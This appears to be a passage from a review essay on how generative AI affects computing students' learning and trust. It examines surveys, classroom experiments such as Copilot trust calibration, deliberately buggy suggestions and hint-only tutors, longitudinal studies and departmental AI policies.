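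The questions don't quite match these labels. Only one of the four questions on early reliance asks whether students use AI before thinking about a problem themselves. The others ask whether they use it before search engines, whether they use it before contacting the instructor, and whether it explains concepts better than the instructor does. A student who struggles with a proof for two hours and then asks a chatbot instead of emailing the instructor would score high on the question about contacting the instructor, despite having tried the proof alone first.

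"Negative effects" is similarly broad. It includes reduced motivation and harm to critical thinking, but also stress, fear of using AI and worry that classmates are gaining an unfair advantage, so the coefficient of 0.40 is not an estimate of lost learning.

Manikonda and colleagues also sorted the students into four groups. One used AI heavily and reported large benefits, and another used it lightly and reported few. The other two used it moderately, but one reported more benefit than the other, so the amount of use doesn't reliably predict how much students feel they gain. Some of the moderate scores may be artificial, because the researchers scored every "not applicable" answer as 2.5, the middle of the scale.

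Graduate students made up 46% of the heavy-use group and 17% of the light-use group. Groups that used AI more were less confident about completing tasks without it. As in the larger survey, heavy use might have reduced students' confidence, or low confidence might have led them to use AI.

Early reliance was more strongly linked to negative effects among students with higher "evaluation literacy" scores, so the ability to evaluate AI output did not seem to protect them. The link was close to zero (0.03) at a low score, 0.36 at an average score and 0.69 at a high one. Students who are better at judging output may notice more of what they are losing, or careful students may worry more.

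This result depends on how the survey measured evaluation literacy. In six of the eight questions, students rated how important it is to check AI output in various ways. No question tested whether they could find an error, and the security students showed that being cautious about AI does not mean a student will catch a flaw. The average score was 3.52 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so a "low" score was still about 3 and a "high" one was at the top of the scale. The survey therefore compares students who think checking is important with students who think it is very important.

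Students whose instructors discouraged AI reported fewer positive effects (−0.14) than those whose instructors allowed it with limits, but not significantly fewer negative effects. Discouraging AI might deprive students of some help without preventing harm. But instructors may also discourage AI in courses where they expect it to do the most harm, which would hide any protective effect of the policy. Twelve courses are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

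### How much of the concern rests on measurement

Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Benefits*, searched for papers from January 2022 to July 2025 and reviewed 224 that discuss harms of generative AI in university computing education. They recorded whether each paper measured a harm, observed it informally or only suggested that it might occur.

Of the six categories of harm, harms to students' ability to acquire or apply knowledge had the largest share backed by measured evidence, at only 28.2%. Over-reliance belongs to a different category, harms to how students plan and monitor their work, which must therefore have a lower share. The share for cheating and plagiarism was 8.4%.

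Even these figures are generous, because Bernstein and colleagues counted surveys and interviews as measurement and gave each paper one label based on its best evidence for any harm. A paper that measured wrong answers but only speculated about over-reliance would therefore count as measured.

Some of the measured evidence does not show over-reliance. Trust ratings alone cannot show that students are at risk of relying on AI too much or too little, but the review takes the ratings collected by Amoozadeh and colleagues as a sign that sizable groups were. The review also cites a study in which 47% of students accepted one of ChatGPT's solutions, but accepting it was a good decision if it was correct.

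The review also includes a more informative eye-tracking study by Prather and colleagues. Students who had trouble planning and monitoring their work accepted 34.1% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for other students, and the suggestions misled them more often. These difficulties were also more common among students with lower grades, so it is again unclear what came first.

Introductory students accounted for 69.6% of the reported harms and upper-level undergraduates for 12.0%, with graduate students and teaching staff making up the rest. These percentages exclude papers that did not specify the undergraduates' level. Proofs, large designs and specialist work are more common in later courses, so there is the least evidence on the students who do most of the analytical work.

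*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* is one of the few studies to follow such students. It used surveys and focus groups with one class of senior software engineering students during a semester-long architecture project. Some students described relying increasingly on AI, feeling empty and losing motivation, while others kept or regained their own judgement. The study had no comparison group without AI.

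### Reported benefits and unaided tests

*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes upper-level courses that allowed AI on assignments and then gave written quizzes about the assignments. In the end-of-semester survey, 93% of students said that allowing AI reduced their stress and helped them learn more effectively. The quizzes may partly explain the reported learning benefit, since students said the quizzes forced them to read and debug AI-generated code instead of submitting it blindly.

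In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with access did better on tests taken without AI, both immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The immediate gain was 0.27 standard deviations in the July 2026 version of the paper. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

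This is the opposite of the result in the C experiment, but the tasks were different. AI users in the essay study shifted time from writing to reading and searching, which probably helped them learn the facts and concepts on the test. In a programming exercise, writing the code is much of the practice, so students lose more by giving it up.

Evidence from programming courses is mixed. Lepp (2026), in *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, compared survey answers from 210 students in the Tartu Java course with their scores on tests that banned AI. Students who used AI very often rated their understanding lower than non-users did (3.19 versus 3.67 out of 4). But AI use correlated only weakly with test scores (−0.12 to −0.19). Students who used AI mainly for explanations and debugging did no better than the rest.

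Lepp suggests that AI may have helped students keep up if they found the course difficult, but their grades in the previous programming course did not differ significantly from those of other students. The study could also have been too small to detect a real loss. On the second test, the 37 heaviest users averaged 11.1 points out of 16 and the 27 non-users averaged 13.1, but the overall comparison was not statistically significant.

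A course at Purdue University shows a stronger link. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, used a program to check C homework for signs of AI-written code, such as language features the course had not taught or large blocks of code that appeared within minutes. They compared the results with scores on supervised written exams. The correlation was near zero in 2022 and 2023, then strengthened to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. In 2026, staff flagged 267 of 584 students after reviewing their work. Those students averaged 61.9% on the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others.

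Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on AI do not develop independent programming ability. Weaker students may also be more likely to submit AI-written code. In 2026, the correlation was −0.52 at both the first and second midterms. If reliance steadily eroded learning, the correlation would probably have strengthened between the two. The harm might have occurred in the first few weeks, but the result also fits a difference that existed before the course.

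### What longer records add

A one-semester study will not show a difference that takes years to develop. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of AI-personalized teaching in computer science, which found that most studies were that short. The longest records come from mathematics and from schools.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

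On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, about 64% would do so after this fall. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44% for the fall in odds.

On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation other than AI fits both results. The rise suggests that students used AI during those tests, but it does not show what caused the fall on supervised ones. A decline in reading skills could also make word problems harder, and AI could hide that decline on unsupervised tests. The learning times and test answers also come from separate datasets, so the study does not show that the students who saved time were the ones who later did worse.

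*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Stromberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. PPC Land reports that AI raised their homework scores by 18% but lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20%. The full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. The size of the loss may not carry over to university students, who choose their subjects and manage more of their own time, but the delay is a good reason to distrust reassuring results from a single term.

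*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that students' familiarity with AI and their requests for help changed across successive classes at Kyushu University in Japan. Each class had different students, so the comparison does not show how any one student's habits developed.

A stronger study would follow the same computing students through their degrees. It would measure their trust, study habits and ability at the start, record their AI use, and regularly test them without AI on routine and analytical tasks. If students began with similar habits and the heavier users later became less reflective, that would support Choudhuri and colleagues' explanation. If low reflection predicted a later rise in use, that would suggest that less reflective students turn to AI more. A change in workload could still affect both reflection and AI use, so the study would also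 need to record workload, or randomly vary access to AI in some courses.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* reports that OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to measure AI's effects on learning over longer periods. For computing students, separate scores for routine and analytical work would be especially useful, because students may safely forget some syntax that a chatbot reliably supplies, but if they lose the ability to follow a proof, they can't check the chatbot's answer.

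## Classroom studies of how trust changes and can be taught

Most of the surveys described earlier questioned students only once, so they could not show how teaching or experience changes a student's trust. Shah and colleagues questioned the same students three times during a course at the University of California, San Diego, in spring 2025. Teachers elsewhere have tried methods such as giving students faulty AI code to repair, asking them about their own programs, or providing a tutor that withholds answers.

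### A lecture and a ten-day project

The San Diego study followed 71 students in an advanced software engineering course. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, and most of the others had used it only for small tasks. The students answered the six-item trust survey at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture, and again after a project.

The instructor spent 10 minutes of the lecture on how language models produce text, including why the same prompt can give different answers, and 15 minutes demonstrating Copilot's features. Students then used Copilot on a small task for 13 minutes. Afterwards the instructor showed the solution and used Copilot to redo one of the students' earlier projects. The demonstrations included some of Copilot's mistakes by design.

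For the project, each student had ten days to use Copilot to add a "Go to Definition" command to IDLE, an editor with about 23,500 lines of code. The second and third surveys also asked students whether their trust had changed.

| Students reporting that their trust | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

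UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* describes the first rise in trust as affecting a majority of students, but it affected 35 of 71, just under half.

The second row covers changes since the start of the project, so a student whose trust fell during the project may still have ended up trusting Copilot more than before the lecture. Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the lecture, 17 reported another rise after the project and 14 reported a fall. Among the other 36, about 11 reported a rise and 12 a fall. Students whose trust rose after the lecture were only slightly more likely than the others to lose trust later (40% versus 33%).

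The survey scores show which kinds of trust changed.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output matches a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I understand it, so I know what it will do next | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
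| I prefer to use it | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Average of all six | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Only three changes between one survey and the next were statistically significant. Students felt better able to predict Copilot and more inclined to use it after the lecture, and they rated its output closer to a competent person's after the project. The prediction and preference items account for almost nine-tenths of the rise in the average score during the lecture. The three items that mention trust or belief directly rose by only 0.13 to 0.19 over the whole study. Shah and colleagues' summary that trust increased on average is correct for the combined score, but most of the increase came from items that don't measure willingness to believe Copilot.

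After the project, 57% of the students whose trust in Copilot had risen mentioned that it produced correct code, while 54% of those whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. All the students had done the same assignment, but both changes could have been reasonable if Copilot worked better for some students than for others.

### A competent person and a competent programmer

During the project, students' agreement that Copilot's output matches a highly competent person's rose from 2.86 to 3.14. Yet 36.6% of the students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, meaning that they had to do part of the task themselves. Trust fell for also 36.6% of the students, but the two groups only partly overlapped. Of the students whose trust fell, 54% made this comment, compared with 29% of the others.

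Shah and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to the size of the project, which was large enough for Copilot to do some hard parts well and fail at others. One student found that Copilot could not identify the right file for the new menu option, even with the whole code base as context. Another said it designed the feature well but could not handle unusual cases. A student could reasonably admire the code Copilot wrote for finding a definition and still conclude that someone has to know where that code belongs.

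The averages are also consistent with different students having held the two views. A score of 3.14 is barely above neutral, and the 63% who did not mention needing a competent programmer could have caused the rise. Shah and colleagues do not report how the students who did mention it rated Copilot's output.

The project used a 2025 version of Copilot, and a current coding assistant would probably be better at finding the right file.

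### No comparison group and no measure of accuracy

No group of students went without the lecture or the project, so the study can't show how much either one changed trust. The lecture's explanation of language models, its demonstrations and the students' own use of Copilot all came between the same two surveys, so their effects can't be separated either. Shah and colleagues suggest that the explanation helped students feel they could predict what Copilot would do. That is plausible, but watching it work for half an hour could have had the same effect.

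They also acknowledge that an instructor who introduces a tool and mentions its use in industry may seem to endorse it. Answering the same trust questions three times may have changed students' attitudes too.

More importantly, the study did not measure whether students' trust became more accurate. Suppose Copilot succeeds at 80% of requests to write a function but only 20% of requests to find the right file. If a student first expects 50% for both and later expects 70%, the student's expectations become more accurate for writing functions but less accurate for finding files. The survey would record only a rise in trust. It would also record a rise if a student merely felt able to predict Copilot, even if the predictions were wrong.

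Students could instead estimate Copilot's chance of success before each request and record whether it succeeded. If the instructor explained language models to only half of them, chosen at random, the results would show whether the explanation improved their estimates. The university says the researchers planned to repeat the study with 200 students. A larger sample would give more precise averages but not separate the effects of the lecture and the project unless the design also changed.

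### The four recommendations

Shah and colleagues make four recommendations to teachers, each based on something they observed.

| Recommendation | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Have students use coding assistants on tasks of varying difficulty, including large code bases | More students reported a fall in trust after the project than after the lecture and its small task |
| Make sure students can understand, change, debug and test code without AI | Students based their trust on whether Copilot's output was correct, which they can judge only if they can check it |
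| Explain how AI tools generate their output | Agreement that Copilot is predictable rose by about one point after the lecture, and 17% of those whose trust rose mentioned understanding how it works |
| Demonstrate the tool's features | Of those whose trust rose after the lecture, 29% mentioned learning about features and 26% Copilot's use of the code base as context |

Giving students varied tasks and teaching them to check code have the best support. Varied tasks let students see where a tool fails, and being able to check code helps whether their trust is too high or too low. The physics students in Oslo lacked this ability and could not follow their own simulations.

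The evidence for the other two is that they seemed to raise trust or familiarity, which helps only students who trusted the tool too little. In the Edinburgh survey, students who said they understood language models reported slightly less trust than other students. Explaining how the models work might therefore raise trust in some students and lower it in others, and neither study shows whether the change would be in the right direction.

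### Trust in team projects

*LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 39 second-year students at Newcastle University and interviewed eight of them about a seven-week project. The students could use AI for code but not for the written design report. The study dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

Several interviewees said their trust had grown during the project. One had trusted AI from the start and came to trust it more, at least for writing "very simple things". Another said newer versions were one reason, so some of the change may have been a sensible response to a better tool. One student's trust fell. Another never fully trusted AI code, and tested it on a separate copy of the project before adding it to the team's work.

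Students working in a team may receive AI-generated code from someone else, a problem the San Diego students did not have. One project manager had to debug code that teammates had treated as a black box. A survey respondent spent hours fixing AI-written code without having been told where it came from. Such students might trust the code because they trust the teammate, who may never have read it. Kharrufa and colleagues recommend that tools make AI use visible to other team members. Students would then know to check the code more carefully, although they still wouldn't know whether the teammate had already checked it.

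The study's eight interviews are too few to show whether trust usually rises or falls in team projects, and seven of the interviewees were men.

### Practice with faulty suggestions

Modern chatbots solve most introductory exercises correctly, so students get little practice in finding chatbot mistakes. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* by adding bugs to correct AI-generated code. In their study, 917 students in a first-year C course at the University of Auckland wrote prompts for five small programs.

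If the AI's code failed the course's tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, a second AI step tried to introduce a small bug, such as adding two instead of one for each negative number in a program that counted them. The instructions warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them which tests the code had failed.

| First faulty program in a session | Already faulty | Bug added |
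|---|---|---|
| Student's first response was to edit the code | 45% | 68% |
| Student's first response was to write a new prompt | 52% | 31% |
| Student's next attempt succeeded | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

Students were more likely to edit the code themselves when the bug had been added, and they usually succeeded. Each added bug was a small change to a working program, so the higher success rate does not show that students learned more from these bugs, as Pădurean and colleagues also note. The study had no comparison group and no later test.

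The exercise also gave students little practice in deciding when to trust AI. They knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so they had to find the fault but didn't have to judge whether there was one. Only about 7% of the programs they received were correct, so a student who distrusted every program would have been right about 93% of the time. That habit would serve students poorly with an ordinary chatbot. One student even speculated that commercial models give wrong answers to keep people prompting. Students would get more practice in judgement if they received a mix of correct and faulty programs and had to decide which to accept before seeing the test results.

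*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Clover, a coding assistant that comes closer to this. Clover suggests one line at a time, and occasionally the line is deliberately misleading, such as one that subtracts from a counter that should go up. The researchers tested it with 55 students in a second programming course at Temple University, who did not know about the misleading lines.

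Students who more often pressed Tab to accept suggestions also accepted more of the misleading ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Hutchison and colleagues see frequent use of Tab as a possible sign of inattention. However, much of the correlation is built into the measure, because students fail a check by accepting a misleading line. If two students accept lines at random, one accepting 80% and the other 20%, they will fail about 80% and 20% of the checks respectively, even though neither can tell good lines from bad.

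As with the two ratios for appropriate reliance, a better measure would count how often each student accepts correct lines as well as misleading ones. Clover did not tell students which checks they had failed, so this tested their attention, not a teaching method. Hutchison and colleagues suggest adding that feedback in future.

### Having students explain their code

Some courses let students use AI freely but require them to explain the result in an interview. The interview gives students a reason to ask the chatbot for explanations, which experiments have linked to better learning than having it do the task.

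*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) studied an introductory course at Utah State University that lifted its ban on AI in autumn 2025. After each weekly assignment, the 96 students had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant about how their code worked and why they had written it that way. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark, and students who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

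Average scores on two supervised exams did not differ significantly from those of students who took the same exams in 2023 and 2024. The differences ranged from a fall of 0.15% to a rise of 2.38%. Fowles and colleagues say in their introduction that the course improved understanding, which these results do not show. But the test statistics imply that a fall of more than about 3% on either exam is unlikely, which is reassuring about allowing AI in this form.

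The results can't show that the interviews prevented harm, because no class could use AI freely without interviews. The course also replaced some lectures with videos and in-class exercises. Students in the earlier classes may also have used AI. Pasted text made up 61% of the characters entered in assignments in 2024, when AI was banned, and 68% in 2025. "Pasting" here includes any insertion of more than two characters, so some of it would have been the students' own code.

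The time students spent on assignments did not change significantly, although they pasted more. In the end-of-term survey, 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code, and 65% said the interviews helped them avoid relying on AI too much.

Interviews take a lot of staff time. Interviewing 96 students for 15 minutes each takes 24 hours a week, or a little over two hours for each of the course's 11 teaching assistants. A class of 600 would need 150 hours a week. At a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), teachers' most consistent objection to oral assessment was that it is hard to scale.

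One possible solution is to have AI question students about their code. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that gave 247 students in an operating systems course oral exams on their own programs. The students' oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but a moderate one with their average grades (0.42). Nearly all the programs passed the automated tests, so working code was no longer a good sign that a student understood it.

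The correlation with grades suggests that the oral exam measured something academically relevant, which could be understanding of the code, general ability, or skill at answering questions. The correlation doesn't show that students learned more because they expected the exam.

The oral exam protocol in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) tests whether students checked the AI's work, while most oral exams test only whether they understand the code. The instructor removes all comments from the code beforehand, so students can't read out the AI's explanations, and asks whether they overrode anything the AI suggested. Students who don't reach a set standard on verification fail, however good their other answers are. This directly rewards appropriate reliance, provided the examiner can tell whether a student actually checked the work or only rehearsed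 a description of checking it.

### Tutors that withhold answers

Another approach is to change the chatbot so that it gives hints instead of solutions. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course at the University of Florida to one of four such chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and two were Socratic, replying only with guiding questions. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had access only to the chat. The analysis covers 132 students.

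| Tutor | Rating for help in completing tasks, out of 5 | Messages per problem | Students who fully explained a bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, sees only the chat | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Socratic, sees only the chat | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

Students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their code significantly lower than the others. Seven of its 30 users (23%) turned to another chatbot during the study, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. This difference and the differences in how well students explained the bug could be due to chance.

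The bug was in a function that adds up the values around a cell in a 10 × 10 table. Near the bottom or right edge, the function tries to read cells that do not exist, and Python stops with an error. Near the top or left edge, it uses negative positions, which Python counts from the end of the list, so the function can return a wrong total without warning. A student who had only made the error message disappear might not be able to explain this.

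The experiment compared only tutors that withheld complete solutions, so it does not show whether they are better than an ordinary chatbot. *AI literacy over tool design* (Azimi, 2026) made that comparison in a master's course in data analysis at Delft University of Technology. Sixteen randomly chosen students had a coach that gave a limited number of hints and wrote no code, while 17 could use any AI tools. After seven weeks, the groups had similar assignment scores and similar gains on a test of concepts, but the coached students were more confident.

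With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some coached students also looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI, which would make the groups more alike. Azimi cites a much larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues on nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better on practice problems but worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose tutor gave only hints did not do worse in the exam.

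In both Delft groups, students who had made their own rules for using AI did better. Some wrote a solution first and used AI only to check it, and others wrote the logic themselves and left the syntax to AI. Azimi concludes that such rules are worth teaching. They may be, but the students who invented them may already have been more capable or careful. Teaching the same rules to a random half of a class would be a fairer test.

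*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025) describes a programming tutor whose restrictions students could switch off. Their main reasons for doing so were wanting help with solving problems, lacking time or self-control, and curiosity. Students under time pressure are also less likely to check a full solution carefully, so they may switch off the restrictions when the restrictions would be most useful.

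### Programming before AI

Even without a special tool, teachers can influence how students use AI. According to *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (2025), a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students found that most used AI for quick answers, but those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to use it to learn. The survey was not limited to computing, and professors who encourage thoughtful use may also set different kinds of work, which could help explain the difference.

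Brigham Young University–Idaho instead postpones AI for two semesters, while computer science students do all the foundational work themselves (BYU-Idaho, *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code*, 2026). In some classes, they receive code on paper and write down in pencil what it does. Instructors in later courses expect them to use AI in projects. Nathan Jack, who chairs the department, says employers described AI as a magnifier that can amplify a programmer's weaknesses as well as their strengths.

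BYU-Idaho's policy resembles Shah and colleagues' second recommendation, that students should be able to understand and test code without AI. It is the opposite of Utah State's, which allows AI from the first course and uses interviews to check understanding. The policy is an example of what a department can try, but BYU-Idaho has not published results showing that its students judge AI code better than other students do. Reading code on paper could help students find a coding assistant's mistakes, but they would still have to use one to learn which mistakes to expect.
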